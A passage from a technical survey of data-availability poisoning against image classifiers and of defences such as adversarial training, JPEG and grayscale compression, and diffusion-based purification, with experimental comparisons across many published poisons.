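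These results make it risky to choose too small a radius, while too large a radius lowers accuracy by a few points at a time. A trainer can also find a good radius by experiment. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, point out that victims of availability poisoning have an advantage over victims of backdoors, because they can measure the accuracy they are missing and adjust the training to recover it. This requires some trustworthy test images, and each radius tried takes another compute-intensive training run.

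The trainer chooses which kinds of change the search may make, as well as the radius. Tao and colleagues demonstrated this on images with a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. A zero always accompanies a car and a one always accompanies a truck, so the digit acts as a shortcut. With ordinary training, a VGG-16 network scored 99.9% on such images, but only 49.1% when the digits no longer matched the photographs. Shah and colleagues had already tried adversarial training on these images with a radius of 0.3 for every pixel, but the network still scored only 51.6% on the mismatched images. Tao and colleagues instead let the search change the digit without limit, but not the photograph. The network then scored 91.2% on the mismatched images, but the trainers had to know which half of the picture contained the shortcut.

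## When does adversarial training fail?

Adversarial training guarantees that a network's average loss on clean images is no higher than its worst-case loss on the poisoned ones, but only if the training radius is at least as large as the poisoner's budget and both are measured in the same norm. Even then, the guarantee is of little use unless the trainer can make the worst-case loss small. Most poisons that beat adversarial training rely on a radius that is too small, and the trainer can usually defeat them by enlarging it. Poisons that break the guarantee in another way are rarer and harder to defend against.

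### A radius smaller than the budget

EM fails against adversarial training because it lowers the loss on the poisoned images themselves, while adversarial training uses the highest-loss images near them. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the training loss on EM's images with the loss on clean images and found that the difference disappeared as the training radius grew.

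Their own poison, REM, lowers the worst-case loss instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_{\|\gamma_i\|_\infty\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f'(x_i+\delta_i+\gamma_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the poison, $\epsilon$ its budget, and $\rho$ the radius the poisoner expects the trainer to use. The innermost step imitates the trainer by finding the change $\gamma_i$ that most increases the surrogate's loss. The middle step looks for a poison that keeps the loss low even after that change, and the outer step trains the surrogate on the resulting images. The gradient of the inner maximum has no closed form, so Fu and colleagues first find $\gamma_i$ by projected gradient descent, then hold it fixed while they adjust $\delta_i$.

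The budget $\epsilon$ has to be larger than $\rho$. Otherwise the imitation trainer could choose $\gamma_i=-\delta_i$ and restore the original image, so that

$$\max_{\|\gamma_i\|_\infty\le\rho}\mathcal{L}\big(f'(x_i+\delta_i+\gamma_i;\theta),y_i\big)\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}\big(f'(x_i;\theta),y_i\big)$$

and no poison could push the loss below its value on the clean image. This is the argument behind the guarantee, seen from the poisoner's side. With a budget of 8/255 and a $\rho$ of 4/255, the trainer can take back only four of the eight steps by which the poisoner moved a pixel value.

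REM's perturbations also have to work after the random cropping and flipping that trainers routinely apply. At each step the poisoner draws several random transformations, finds the worst-case change for each transformed image, and averages the gradients. Without this averaging, REM gives almost no protection against adversarial training. For a poison with $\rho=4/255$ and a training radius of 4/255, accuracy was 48.16% with averaging and 89.41% without it, compared with 89.51% for clean data. Against ordinary training, however, REM cut accuracy further without averaging (to 18.55%) than with it (to 27.09%). These results, from Fu and colleagues' own experiments, contradict their conclusion that REM without averaging has no protective power at all.

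The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where every poison has a budget of 8/255. The columns give the training radius, and the REM rows differ in the radius $\rho$ that the poisoner prepared for.

| Training data | Ordinary | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66% | 93.74% | 92.37% | 90.90% | 89.51% |
| EM | 13.20% | 22.08% | 71.43% | 87.71% | 88.62% |
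| REM, ρ = 0 | 15.18% | 27.20% | 75.42% | 88.08% | 89.15% |
| REM, ρ = 1/255 | 13.05% | 14.28% | 29.78% | 73.08% | 86.34% |
| REM, ρ = 2/255 | 20.60% | 22.60% | 25.41% | 46.18% | 75.14% |
| REM, ρ = 3/255 | 20.67% | 25.11% | 27.29% | 30.85% | 47.51% |
| REM, ρ = 4/255 | 27.09% | 28.21% | 30.69% | 35.80% | 48.16% |

At a training radius of 4/255, EM no longer has an effect, but the strongest versions of REM still lower the trained model's accuracy by more than 40 points. Each version of REM weakens once the training radius exceeds $\rho$, the radius it was built for. With $\rho=0$, REM is EM with averaging over transformations, and it does no better than EM, so averaging is necessary but not sufficient. Versions with a larger $\rho$ do less damage to ordinary training. At a training radius of 4/255, the version built for 4/255 did no better than the one built for 3/255.

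REM was weaker on the two harder datasets. At 4/255, it reduced accuracy from 64.50% to 27.10% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.62% to 41.66% on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet.

### Which part of REM does the work?

REM uses worst-case changes twice, once to train the surrogate and once to compute the poison. In *Stable Unlearnable Example*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested REM without each use in turn, at a training radius of 4/255. Full REM left 46.72% accuracy in their run. Removing the worst-case changes from surrogate training raised accuracy to 88.28%, which left almost no protection, while removing them only from the poison computation lowered it to 37.90%.

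The poison therefore needs an adversarially trained surrogate, but hardening the poison against worst-case changes seems to weaken it. Liu and colleagues suspect that these changes are too similar, so the poison overfits to them and fails against others. Their alternative, stable error-minimising noise (SEM), exposes the poison to random changes of the same size while still training the surrogate on worst-case ones. SEM reduced accuracy to 30.26%, and generating the poison took 6 hours instead of 22. In their wider comparison, which used versions of REM matched to each training radius, accuracy at 2/255 was 11.49% with SEM and 25.41% with REM. At 4/255, it was 31.92% with SEM and 48.16% with REM.

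In *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues proposed a similar design for a different reason. They argue that REM's surrogate is not robust, because with $\rho$ smaller than $\epsilon$ it trains on nearly the same inputs as EM's. The experiment by Liu and colleagues counts against this explanation, since REM stopped working when its surrogate was not adversarially trained. But the new method works well. The poisoner first computes each change by ordinary error minimisation against the current surrogate, then adversarially trains the surrogate on the poisoned images. Worst-case changes therefore enter only through the surrogate's training, as in the version of REM that left 37.90%.

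Fang and colleagues also add a penalty to the surrogate's loss:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(f'(x_i;\theta)_k-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $f'(x_i;\theta)_k$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to class $k$ for the clean image $x_i$. The penalty is zero when the surrogate spreads its probability evenly, as if guessing. The aim is to make the surrogate resemble the network that the poisoner hopes to produce, because Fang and colleagues noticed that REM's surrogate still learned a good deal about clean images.

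With $\rho=4/255$, their poison reduced accuracy to 15.38% at a training radius of 2/255 and 23.12% at 4/255, compared with 30.04% and 48.16% for REM. The advantage at 4/255 was smaller on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 23.00% with their poison and 27.35% with REM. The comparison stops at 4/255, half the poisoner's budget, so it doesn't show how well the method works against a trainer who uses a larger radius.

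Zhu and colleagues ran that test for REM and SEM in 2026, training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radii up to the full budget of 8/255.

| Training radius | Clean | REM | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 94.45% | 22.94% | 14.78% |
| 2/255 | 91.95% | 30.64% | 19.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.77% | 39.45% | 29.77% |
| 6/255 | 87.54% | 81.91% | 86.82% |
| 8/255 | 85.10% | 85.99% | 85.99% |

REM and SEM lose most of their effect as the training radius increases from 4/255 to 6/255. Zhu and colleagues write that these poisons work only when the training radius is less than half the budget, but in their table both still do severe damage at exactly half. At 6/255, SEM lowers accuracy by less than a point and REM by about six. At 8/255, neither lowers accuracy beyond the usual reduction from adversarial training.

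The poisons' effect collapses before the radius reaches 8/255, where the guarantee begins. At a radius of 6/255, the trainer's changes can cancel all but 2/255 of the poison in each pixel value, and the remainder is probably too faint to compete with the content of the image. REM and SEM are therefore best understood as poisons against trainers who choose a small radius to preserve accuracy, which is a sensible choice against AR or NTGA.

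A poisoner could respond by raising the budget. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes a poison meant to work against both ordinary and adversarial training, with noise computed on an adversarially trained network. The paper illustrates it with a budget of 32/255, which is four times the usual one and about an eighth of a pixel's full range. It shows poisoned images beside clean ones to demonstrate that the labels remain correct, which is a lower standard than making the changes invisible. That standard might be enough for a saboteur, but not for someone who wants to post a selfie without visible noise.

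### A change that the norm does not cover

Adversarial training with an L-infinity radius of 8/255 prepares the network for small changes to every pixel value, but OPS makes a large change to one pixel. Suppose OPS turns a mid-grey pixel, with a value of 128 in each colour channel, white (255). The trainer's search can lower each value only to 247, which is still 119 steps from the original. The original image lies far outside the region on which the network trains, so the guarantee does not apply.

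The search also can't remove the shortcut, because every image in the class keeps a nearly white pixel in the same place. In the worked Gaussian example, adversarial training discarded weak features, whose means were smaller than the training radius, and kept the strong one. By that standard, the OPS pixel is a strong feature. Adversarial training could even make the network more dependent on the pixel by removing some of the weaker features the network would otherwise use.

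Wu and colleagues report that adversarial training does not remove the effect of OPS. It reached only 10.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10-S, in which every image carries both the OPS pixel and EM noise, compared with 83.02% on images with EM noise alone. The pixel must therefore be responsible for most of the difference, though the 10.61% figure does not measure the effect of OPS alone.

OPS images still contain the content a network could learn from. A network trained on clean data correctly classified 99.52% of the same images after Wu and colleagues had added the OPS pixel. But under ordinary training, a network that learns from OPS images reaches 90% training accuracy while its parameters are still much closer to their starting values than they would be with clean data. Training stops at a nearby solution that relies on the pixel. Starting from a network that already classified clean images well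 did not help, because further training on OPS images led to the same kind of poor solution.

It is tempting to explain all this by the fact that OPS has an L0 budget while the trainer uses L-infinity, but a mismatch of norms is not enough. LSP has an L2 budget of 1.30, spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. If every value changed by the same amount, the change would be

$$\frac{1.30}{\sqrt{3072}}\times255=\frac{1.30}{55.4}\times255\approx6\ \text{steps}$$

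or 6/255, which is inside a training radius of 8/255. LSP's blocks vary in strength, so some values may move by more than eight steps and the guarantee does not strictly hold. Still, the search can cancel most of the pattern. AR's changes are smaller still on average, and a radius of 2/255 was enough to undo them.

Turning the grey pixel white changes the image by only $\sqrt{3}\times127/255\approx0.86$ in the L2 norm, less than LSP's 1.30. Adversarial training fails against OPS despite this small total change because OPS concentrates it in one pixel.

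Switching to adversarial training with an L2 radius of 1.74 would cover any change to a single pixel and so bring OPS under the guarantee. But that region also contains every change that an L-infinity radius of 8/255 allows, plus many that are concentrated in fewer pixels. The network would have to withstand all of them, and would probably lose more accuracy than it does with the usual radius. An L0 search would fit OPS more closely, but it would be slow. Trying all 8,192 of the OPS poisoner's candidates would take 8,192 passes through the network per image, instead of the usual seven or so. An L0 search also would not protect against EM, whose noise covers the whole picture, so the trainer has to know or guess what sort of change the poisoner made.

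### A guarantee that permits low accuracy

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, tested a poison called entangled features (EntF) under the conditions of the guarantee, with the poisoning budget and the trainer's radius both set to 8/255 in the same norm. EntF still lowered the accuracy of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by 13.31 points, seven times the drop from earlier poisons in the same setting. The researchers equate this drop with discarding 83% of the training data.

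EM and LSP make the classes easier to tell apart by giving each one a pattern of its own. EntF makes them harder to tell apart. The code published by Wen and colleagues does this in three steps. The poisoner first trains a reference network adversarially, with a radius of 4/255 in their example. Next, the poisoner runs the images through it and averages the internal features of each class to find the class's centroid. Finally, the poisoner alters each image, within the budget, according to one of two rules:

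$$\text{push:}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} d\big(F(x_i+\delta_i),\,\mu_{y_i}\big)\qquad\quad \text{pull:}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} d\big(F(x_i+\delta_i),\,\mu_{y_i'}\big)$$

where $F$ gives the reference network's features, $\mu_{y_i}$ is the centroid of the image's own class, $\mu_{y_i'}$ is the centroid of the nearest other class, and $d$ is a distance. As Li and colleagues explain, the push version drives images away from their own class and the pull version draws them towards a neighbouring one. Either way, images with different labels come to share features. Because the reference network has had adversarial training, these tend to be the robust features on which an adversarially trained network has to rely.

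An extension of the Gaussian example shows how this can work without breaking the guarantee. The strong feature still has mean 1, but 1,111 medium features, each with mean 0.03, replace the weak ones. Together, the medium features are again as informative as the strong feature. With a training radius of 0.02, adversarial training on clean data treats each medium feature's mean as 0.01, so it gives these features less weight but still uses them.

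If the poisoner instead uses a budget of 0.02 to weaken every feature, the means of the medium features fall to 0.01. This is still on the correct side of zero, so ordinary training continues to use them. In adversarial training, the trainer's worst-case change subtracts another 0.02, which brings the means to −0.01, so the medium features are discarded. The resulting clean accuracy is as follows:

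| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| All features weakened | 89.8% | 84.1% |

In general, adversarial training with radius $r$ removes features with means up to $r$, and the poison raises that limit to $r+\epsilon$. Most of the damage comes from the training radius rather than the poison. The guarantee still holds, because the final classifier's accuracy on clean data (84.1%) is higher than its worst-case accuracy on the poisoned examples (83.1%).

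On CIFAR-10 the guarantee allows far more damage, because it ensures an accuracy of only about 46%. Earlier poisons left accuracy near 85% because they barely affected the robust features. EntF attacks those features directly, which keeps the worst-case loss high, so accuracy can fall further while staying above the guaranteed level.

Later tests of EntF have produced conflicting results. Zhu and colleagues found a drop of 9.4 points at 8/255, somewhat less than the original 13.31, and drops of 10 to 12 points at smaller radii. Fang and colleagues found practically no effect up to 4/255.

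| Training radius | Clean (Zhu) | EntF (Zhu) | Clean (Fang) | EntF (Fang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 94.45% | 91.96% | 94.66% | 94.65% |
| 2/255 | 91.95% | 81.38% | 92.37% | 92.00% |
| 4/255 | 89.77% | 77.95% | 89.51% | 89.52% |
| 6/255 | 87.54% | 76.84% | not tested | not tested |
| 8/255 | 85.10% | 75.72% | not tested | not tested |

The clean results nearly match, so the difference probably comes from how each group made the poison. The poison's strength may depend on whether they used push or pull, or on the reference network. Zhu and colleagues describe EntF as ineffective at small radii, although that description fits Fang and colleagues' results better than Zhu and colleagues' own. Nobody has contradicted the main finding at 8/255, and one independent test supports it.

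Both groups agree that EntF barely harms ordinary training. A trainer facing only EntF, with some clean test images, would do best to drop adversarial training and could expect about 92% accuracy or more. The poisoner can try to prevent this by combining EntF with a poison aimed at ordinary training. Wen and colleagues report that such a hybrid can affect both kinds of training at once.

### Poisons that leave accuracy alone and lower robustness

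The guarantee concerns accuracy on clean images. Some trainers use adversarial training for its original purpose, to make the finished network resist attacks, and a poison can weaken that resistance even while clean accuracy rises. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) call this a stability attack in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*

The poison is a stronger version of HYPO, which alters images to make them easier for a surrogate model to classify. The surrogate is adversarially trained at a small radius of 2/255, which worked better in tests than a surrogate with no adversarial training. The main test used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the poison budget and the adversarial training radius both set to 8/255. The poison raised clean accuracy from 82.17% to 88.07%, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on trained models, from 46.99% to 35.44%.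 The DC, EM, NTGA and TAP poisons had much less effect on robust accuracy, leaving it between 44.79% and 47.25%. On CIFAR-100, the new poison raised clean accuracy by six points and lowered robust accuracy by more than five.

In the original Gaussian example, when the poisoner strengthened the weak features, adversarial training produced nearly the same classifier as ordinary training on clean data, with the same high clean accuracy. But this classifier depends on weak features, so an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.02 at test time reduces its accuracy to 48.9%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be 83.6% accurate under the same attack.

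The remedy is again a larger radius. Tao and colleagues prove that a radius of twice the poisoner's budget $\epsilon$ is always enough to control the loss under test-time attacks of size $\epsilon$. The original image lies within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned one, and an attacker can move it by another $\epsilon$, so a region of radius $2\epsilon$ around the poisoned image contains everything the attacker could produce. In practice, a slightly smaller radius was enough. Training at 14/255 restored accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.63%, a little higher than training on clean data at 8/255.

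Clean accuracy at that radius was 80.00%, eight points lower than at 8/255. Choosing the radius with the highest accuracy on clean test images works well against poisons such as EM, but here a trainer who did so would choose 8/255 and end up with the less robust network.

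## Why can simple image compression restore the data?

A trainer can also process the images before training. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, tried three simple operations on twelve poisons: converting the images to grayscale, saving them as low-quality JPEG files, and reducing the number of colour levels. They report an average accuracy of 81.73% on CIFAR-10, which is 37.97 points above the best earlier preprocessing method and slightly above adversarial training. The trainer compresses each image once and then trains as usual, which adds very little computation.

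The idea comes from work on attacks against trained models. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reduced colour levels and smoothed images to detect adversarial examples. These operations turn many slightly different images into the same one, so a small change often disappears. Someone training on poisoned data needs to remove the change but keep enough of the image to learn from.

### What each operation discards

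Suppose an 8 × 8 pixel patch is a uniform brown, with red, green and blue values of 120, 100 and 80, and is surrounded by pixels of the same colour. One poisoner tints the patch by adding 8 to every red value and subtracting 4 from every green value. Another adds a checkerboard, raising all three values by 8 in one pixel and lowering them by 8 in the next. Both changes stay within the usual limit of 8/255.

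Grayscale conversion replaces the three values with a single brightness. Sidorov and Marshall, in *JPEG*, a set of university lecture slides, give the usual weights:

$$Y=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$$

The tinted patch has the same brightness as the clean one, 103.7, because the changes to red and green cancel. The checkerboard keeps its full strength, with pixels alternating between 111.7 and 95.7. Converting to grayscale therefore removes differences between the colour channels but keeps any pattern of light and dark.

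Bit-depth reduction rounds each value to one of a few levels. Liu, Zhao and Larson kept two bits per value, which allows four levels: 0, 85, 170 and 255. All three values of the clean patch round to 85. In the tinted patch, the red value of 128 is just past the midpoint between 85 and 170, so it rounds to 170, and a change of 8 becomes a change of 85. If pixel values were spread evenly, a change of 8 would cross a midpoint about one time in ten, so rounding would erase most changes this small and enlarge the rest.

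JPEG is more selective. It converts the image to one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually halves the resolution of the colour channels in both directions. It then splits each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to very fine. The formula for the strength of each pattern, which Park and Johnson (2023), in *RGB no more*, use to work out its range, is

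$$X_{u,v}=\frac{\alpha_u\alpha_v}{4}\sum_{m=0}^{7}\sum_{n=0}^{7}x_{m,n}\cos\frac{(2m+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2n+1)v\pi}{16}$$

where $x_{m,n}$ is the value at row $m$ and column $n$, and $u$ and $v$ count how quickly the pattern changes down and across the block. The factor $\alpha$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ when its index is zero and 1 otherwise. An even block with value $x$ has only one non-zero coefficient, $X_{0,0}=8x$.

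JPEG loses most of its information in the next step, which divides each coefficient by a number from a fixed table and rounds the result. The table has larger numbers for fine patterns, which people see less well. The quality setting scales these numbers, as Cogranne (2018) describes in *Determining JPEG Image Standard Quality Factor from the Quantization Tables*. At quality 10, which Liu, Zhao and Larson chose, the numbers are five times their default size, up to a maximum of 255.

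The checkerboard's largest coefficient is about 53 and belongs to the finest pattern. At quality 10, JPEG divides it by 255 and rounds the result to zero. The other coefficients also round to zero, so the checkerboard disappears. At quality 90, the divisor is only 20, so 53 becomes 3 after rounding and 60 after decoding, and the checkerboard survives.

JPEG treats the tint differently. The tint raises one colour channel from 11.6 to 17.3, but at quality 10 a block of uniform colour can store only multiples of about 10.6 in that channel. The clean value rounds to 10.6 and the tinted one to 21.3, so JPEG nearly doubles the tint. With a different starting colour, it could have removed the tint.

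| Processing | Clean patch | Tinted patch | Checkerboard patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120, 100, 80 | 128, 96, 80 | 128, 108, 88 and 112, 92, 72 |
| Grayscale | 104 | 104 | 112 and 96 |
| Two bits | 85, 85, 85 | 170, 85, 85 | 170, 85, 85 and 85, 85, 85 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 123, 104, 89 | 138, 96, 89 | 123, 104, 89 |

This rounding makes a smooth pattern irregular, since the same tint doubles in one block and vanishes in another. That may be enough to stop it from working as a shortcut. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) reports related evidence from poisons aimed at image generators. The perturbations clustered around two values before JPEG compression at quality 25 and followed a single bell-shaped curve afterwards, as random errors would.

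### Why the best operation depends on the poison

Liu, Zhao and Larson group the twelve poisons by how long the poisoner trains the surrogate. DC, NTGA, EM, REM and ShortcutGen (SG) use a slightly trained surrogate. SG also trains a second network to generate the noise. HYPO, TAP, TensorClog (TC) and self-ensemble protection (SEP) use a fully trained surrogate. TC is designed to make the training gradients vanish, and SEP combines several saved versions of a surrogate. LSP, AR and OPS need no surrogate.

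They explain this by noting that networks tend to learn coarse patterns before fine ones. The poisoner computes each perturbation from the surrogate's response to the pixels. A surrogate that has barely begun training responds mainly to broad areas of colour, so its perturbations are smooth and coloured, like the tint. A fully trained surrogate also responds to edges and texture, so its perturbations look more like the checkerboard. Grayscale should therefore work against the smooth, coloured perturbations and JPEG against the fine ones.

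*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed that networks fit low frequencies first. A network learning $\sin(x)+\sin(2x)$, for example, is close to $\sin(x)$ early in training. "Frequency" here means how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes, and the paper states explicitly that it does not mean how quickly brightness varies across an image. The account of poisons, however, requires the image sense. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) cites evidence that the principle holds for both kinds of frequency, so applying it to images is reasonable, though this doesn't follow from the original result.

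Liu, Zhao and Larson also computed perturbations on a surrogate at different stages of its training, and found that the perturbations became finer as the surrogate trained longer. This is better evidence that training length affects the perturbations than a comparison between published poisons, which differ in many other ways.

### Results on twelve poisons

In the main experiment, Liu, Zhao and Larson poisoned the whole CIFAR-10 training set with each method in turn, processed the images, trained a network and measured its accuracy on clean test images. The table leaves out bit-depth reduction and the older methods they used for comparison.

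| Surrogate | Poison | No defence | Grayscale | JPEG, quality 10 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Clean data | 94.68% | 92.41% | 85.38% | 84.99% |
| Slightly trained | DC | 16.30% | 93.07% | 81.84% | 78.00% |
| Slightly trained | NTGA | 42.46% | 74.32% | 69.49% | 70.05% |
| Slightly trained | EM | 21.05% | 93.01% | 81.50% | 84.80% |
| Slightly trained | REM | 25.44% | 92.84% | 82.28% | 82.99% |
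| Slightly trained | SG | 33.05% | 86.42% | 79.49% | 76.38% |
| Fully trained | TC | 88.70% | 79.75% | 85.29% | 84.55% |
| Fully trained | HYPO | 71.54% | 61.86% | 85.45% | 84.91% |
| Fully trained | TAP | 8.17% | 9.11% | 83.87% | 83.31% |
| Fully trained | SEP | 3.85% | 3.57% | 84.37% | 84.12% |
| None | LSP | 19.07% | 82.47% | 83.01% | 84.59% |
| None | AR | 13.28% | 34.04% | 85.15% | 83.17% |
| None | OPS | 36.55% | 42.44% | 82.53% | 14.41% |

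Grayscale worked better than JPEG on all five poisons made with a slightly trained surrogate, and it almost completely undid DC, EM and REM. It had no effect on TAP or SEP. JPEG worked better on all four poisons made with a fully trained surrogate, although one of these, TC, did so little damage that every defence lowered accuracy further.

Like EM, HYPO lowers the surrogate's loss on the true label, but its surrogate is fully trained. Grayscale restored accuracy to 93.01% on EM but only 61.86% on HYPO, ten points worse than no defence, while JPEG brought HYPO to 85.45%. Since both methods lower the loss, the surrogate's training seems to affect what the perturbations look like more than whether the poisoner raises or lowers the loss.

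The three poisons made without a surrogate model use patterns that the poisoner chose directly. AR's noise varies from pixel to pixel, so JPEG removes it. LSP's pattern is a mosaic of uniform coloured blocks, and grayscale and JPEG worked about equally well against it.

JPEG's success with OPS is more surprising, since a large change to one pixel defeats adversarial training. JPEG spreads that change over all 64 coefficients of the pixel's block. When a grey pixel turns white, it rises by 127 steps, but each coefficient changes by at most about 30. At quality 10 the smallest divisor for brightness is 50, so on an even patch nearly all of these changes round to zero.

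Using two bits per value was less reliable than either of the other operations. It restored HYPO to 83.50% but EM only to 36.46%, which fits the worked example, where a few exaggerated changes remained.

The headline average of 81.73% matches the average JPEG result over eleven of the poisons, excluding TC. Over all twelve, JPEG averages 82.02% and adversarial training 75.94%. Nearly all of the gap comes from OPS, and without it the averages are 81.98% and 81.53%. Adversarial training might also have done better with a smaller radius, as it did on several poisons in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. JPEG's main advantages over adversarial training are therefore that it needs less compute and protects against OPS, rather than that it is more accurate in general.

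Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, repeated much of this with ResNet-18 and found broadly the same division. Grayscale gave 89.15% accuracy on EM and 82.79% on LSP, but only 19.38% on TAP and 9.61% on SEP. They also randomly shuffled the colour channels, which disrupts colour cues but preserves texture. Accuracy rose to 57.64% on EM and 73.04% on LSP but stayed below 15% on TAP, SEP and AR, as one would expect if EM and LSP depend on colour.

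REM fits this explanation less well. In that test, grayscale restored accuracy only to 69.35%, compared with 92.84% in the table above. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* also reports different grayscale figures for REM in different tables. The poisoner trains REM's surrogate adversarially, which is unusual, so the amount of training may not be the only thing that shapes the noise.

### How much compression?

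On clean data, grayscale cost 2.3 points and JPEG at quality 10 cost 9.3, nearly as much as adversarial training. A gentler setting would preserve more of the photographs but also more of the poison. Liu, Chen and Zhang measured both effects on CIFAR-10:

| Training data | No JPEG | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.45% | 90.99% | 89.74% | 87.87% | 87.67% | 83.90% |
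| EM | 24.82% | 25.75% | 44.15% | 55.12% | 70.94% | 80.94% |
| NTGA | 30.22% | 41.57% | 53.70% | 63.48% | 67.31% | 74.64% |
| LSP | 23.92% | 26.17% | 29.94% | 34.72% | 40.20% | 79.34% |
| REM | 23.24% | 67.21% | 81.64% | 82.85% | 83.56% | 82.79% |
| TAP | 19.11% | 20.10% | 64.80% | 78.69% | 84.01% | 83.14% |
| SEP | 8.94% | 12.18% | 64.09% | 83.08% | 87.08% | 82.43% |
| AR | 17.57% | 53.53% | 79.61% | 86.53% | 87.64% | 83.35% |

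Compression at quality 30 removes the fine patterns of SEP and AR almost entirely, and lowering the quality to 10 only damages the photographs further. EM, NTGA and LSP, whose perturbations are smoother, need the harshest setting. REM again behaves more like SEP and AR.

Accuracy on LSP rises especially sharply, from 40.20% at quality 30 to 54.04% at 20 and 79.34% at 10. LSP's 8 × 8 mosaic blocks are the same size as JPEG's, so if the two grids line up, the mosaic changes only the average value of each JPEG block. In these tests LSP had an L2 budget of 1, or about 4.6 steps per value if spread evenly. JPEG rounds a block's average brightness to the nearest 5 steps at quality 20 and the nearest 10 at quality 10. The rounding interval therefore becomes larger than the mosaic's typical change at the same quality settings where accuracy recovers.

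### Why blurring and augmentation do little

Blurring is a poor substitute for JPEG because it weakens every fine pattern in the same proportion, whether the pattern belongs to the poison or to the edge of a wing. JPEG discards weak fine patterns and keeps strong ones, and the poisoner's budget keeps most perturbations weak. A 3 × 3 mean filter, which replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood, would reduce the checkerboard from ±8 to about ±0.9 but leave the tint unchanged. In tests by Liu, Zhao and Larson, a mean filter lowered accuracy on clean data to 45.32%.

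We can learn very little from the Gaussian blur results, because the blur had a standard deviation of 0.1 pixels. At that width, a neighbouring pixel gets $e^{-50}$ times the weight of the central one, which leaves the image unchanged. A median filter, which takes the middle value of each neighbourhood, was the best of the older methods. It discards isolated extreme values and restored accuracy to 85.16% on OPS, but smooth noise passes through it, and accuracy on EM stayed at 21.70%.

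Ordinary augmentation has a different weakness. It treats the photograph and the perturbation alike, so whatever part of the perturbation remains still predicts the label. Cutout blanks out a square of the image, CutMix pastes in a piece of another image, and MixUp averages two images. CutMix and MixUp also blend the labels in the same proportions. Liu, Chen and Zhang tried these three and random rotation on the seven poisons in the table above. Accuracy stayed below 30% in every case except MixUp on EM, which reached 48.26%. Cutout works better against OPS because it sometimes covers the one pixel that OPS changes. In the earlier tests, it raised accuracy on OPS from 36.55% to 67.94%.

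### Choosing without knowing the poison

A trainer usually doesn't know which poison is in the data, and a defence that works against one can fail against another. Converting images to grayscale works well against EM but gives only 3.57% accuracy against SEP. Liu, Zhao and Larson suggest applying grayscale and JPEG together when the poison is unknown. The combination averages 80.72% accuracy over the twelve poisons, slightly less than JPEG alone, and does worse on EM and DC than grayscale alone, which reaches 93%.

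JPEG at quality 10 is therefore the simplest default. Its lowest accuracy was 69.49%, on NTGA. A trainer with some trustworthy test images can do better by training one network on grayscale images and another on JPEG images, then keeping the more accurate one. This takes two ordinary training runs per poison and gives an average accuracy of 85.78% across the poisons. The trainer could also use the test images to check whether a milder JPEG setting is enough, or whether the data needs compression at all.

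These defaults assume the poison was not designed to withstand compression. Newer poisons are, and *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) describes one that keeps model accuracy near random guessing over a wide range of JPEG qualities.

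## How do generative models remove the perturbations?

JPEG compression at quality 10 removes most perturbations, but it also discards fine detail. A generative model learns what images look like, so it can put plausible detail back. The trainer passes each poisoned image through the model, then trains an ordinary classifier on the output with the original labels. These methods differ mainly in how much clean data the trainer needs.

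### Adding noise and taking it away

Most of these methods use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Its developer adds random noise to clean images and trains the network to predict that noise. After $t$ steps of noise, an image $x_0$ becomes

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \alpha_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s)$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\beta_s$ sets how much noise step $s$ adds. As $t$ grows, $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the photograph fades into static. The network $\epsilon_\phi$ receives the noisy image and the step number, and training minimises the average of $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\phi(x_t,t)\|^2$.

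The trained network can then run the steps backwards. Each backward step subtracts a little of the predicted noise and adds some fresh noise $\epsilon'$:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\phi(x_t,t)\right)+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\epsilon'$$

These steps turn pure noise into a new image, and they turn a photograph with a moderate amount of noise into a clean image that resembles the photograph.

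### AVATAR

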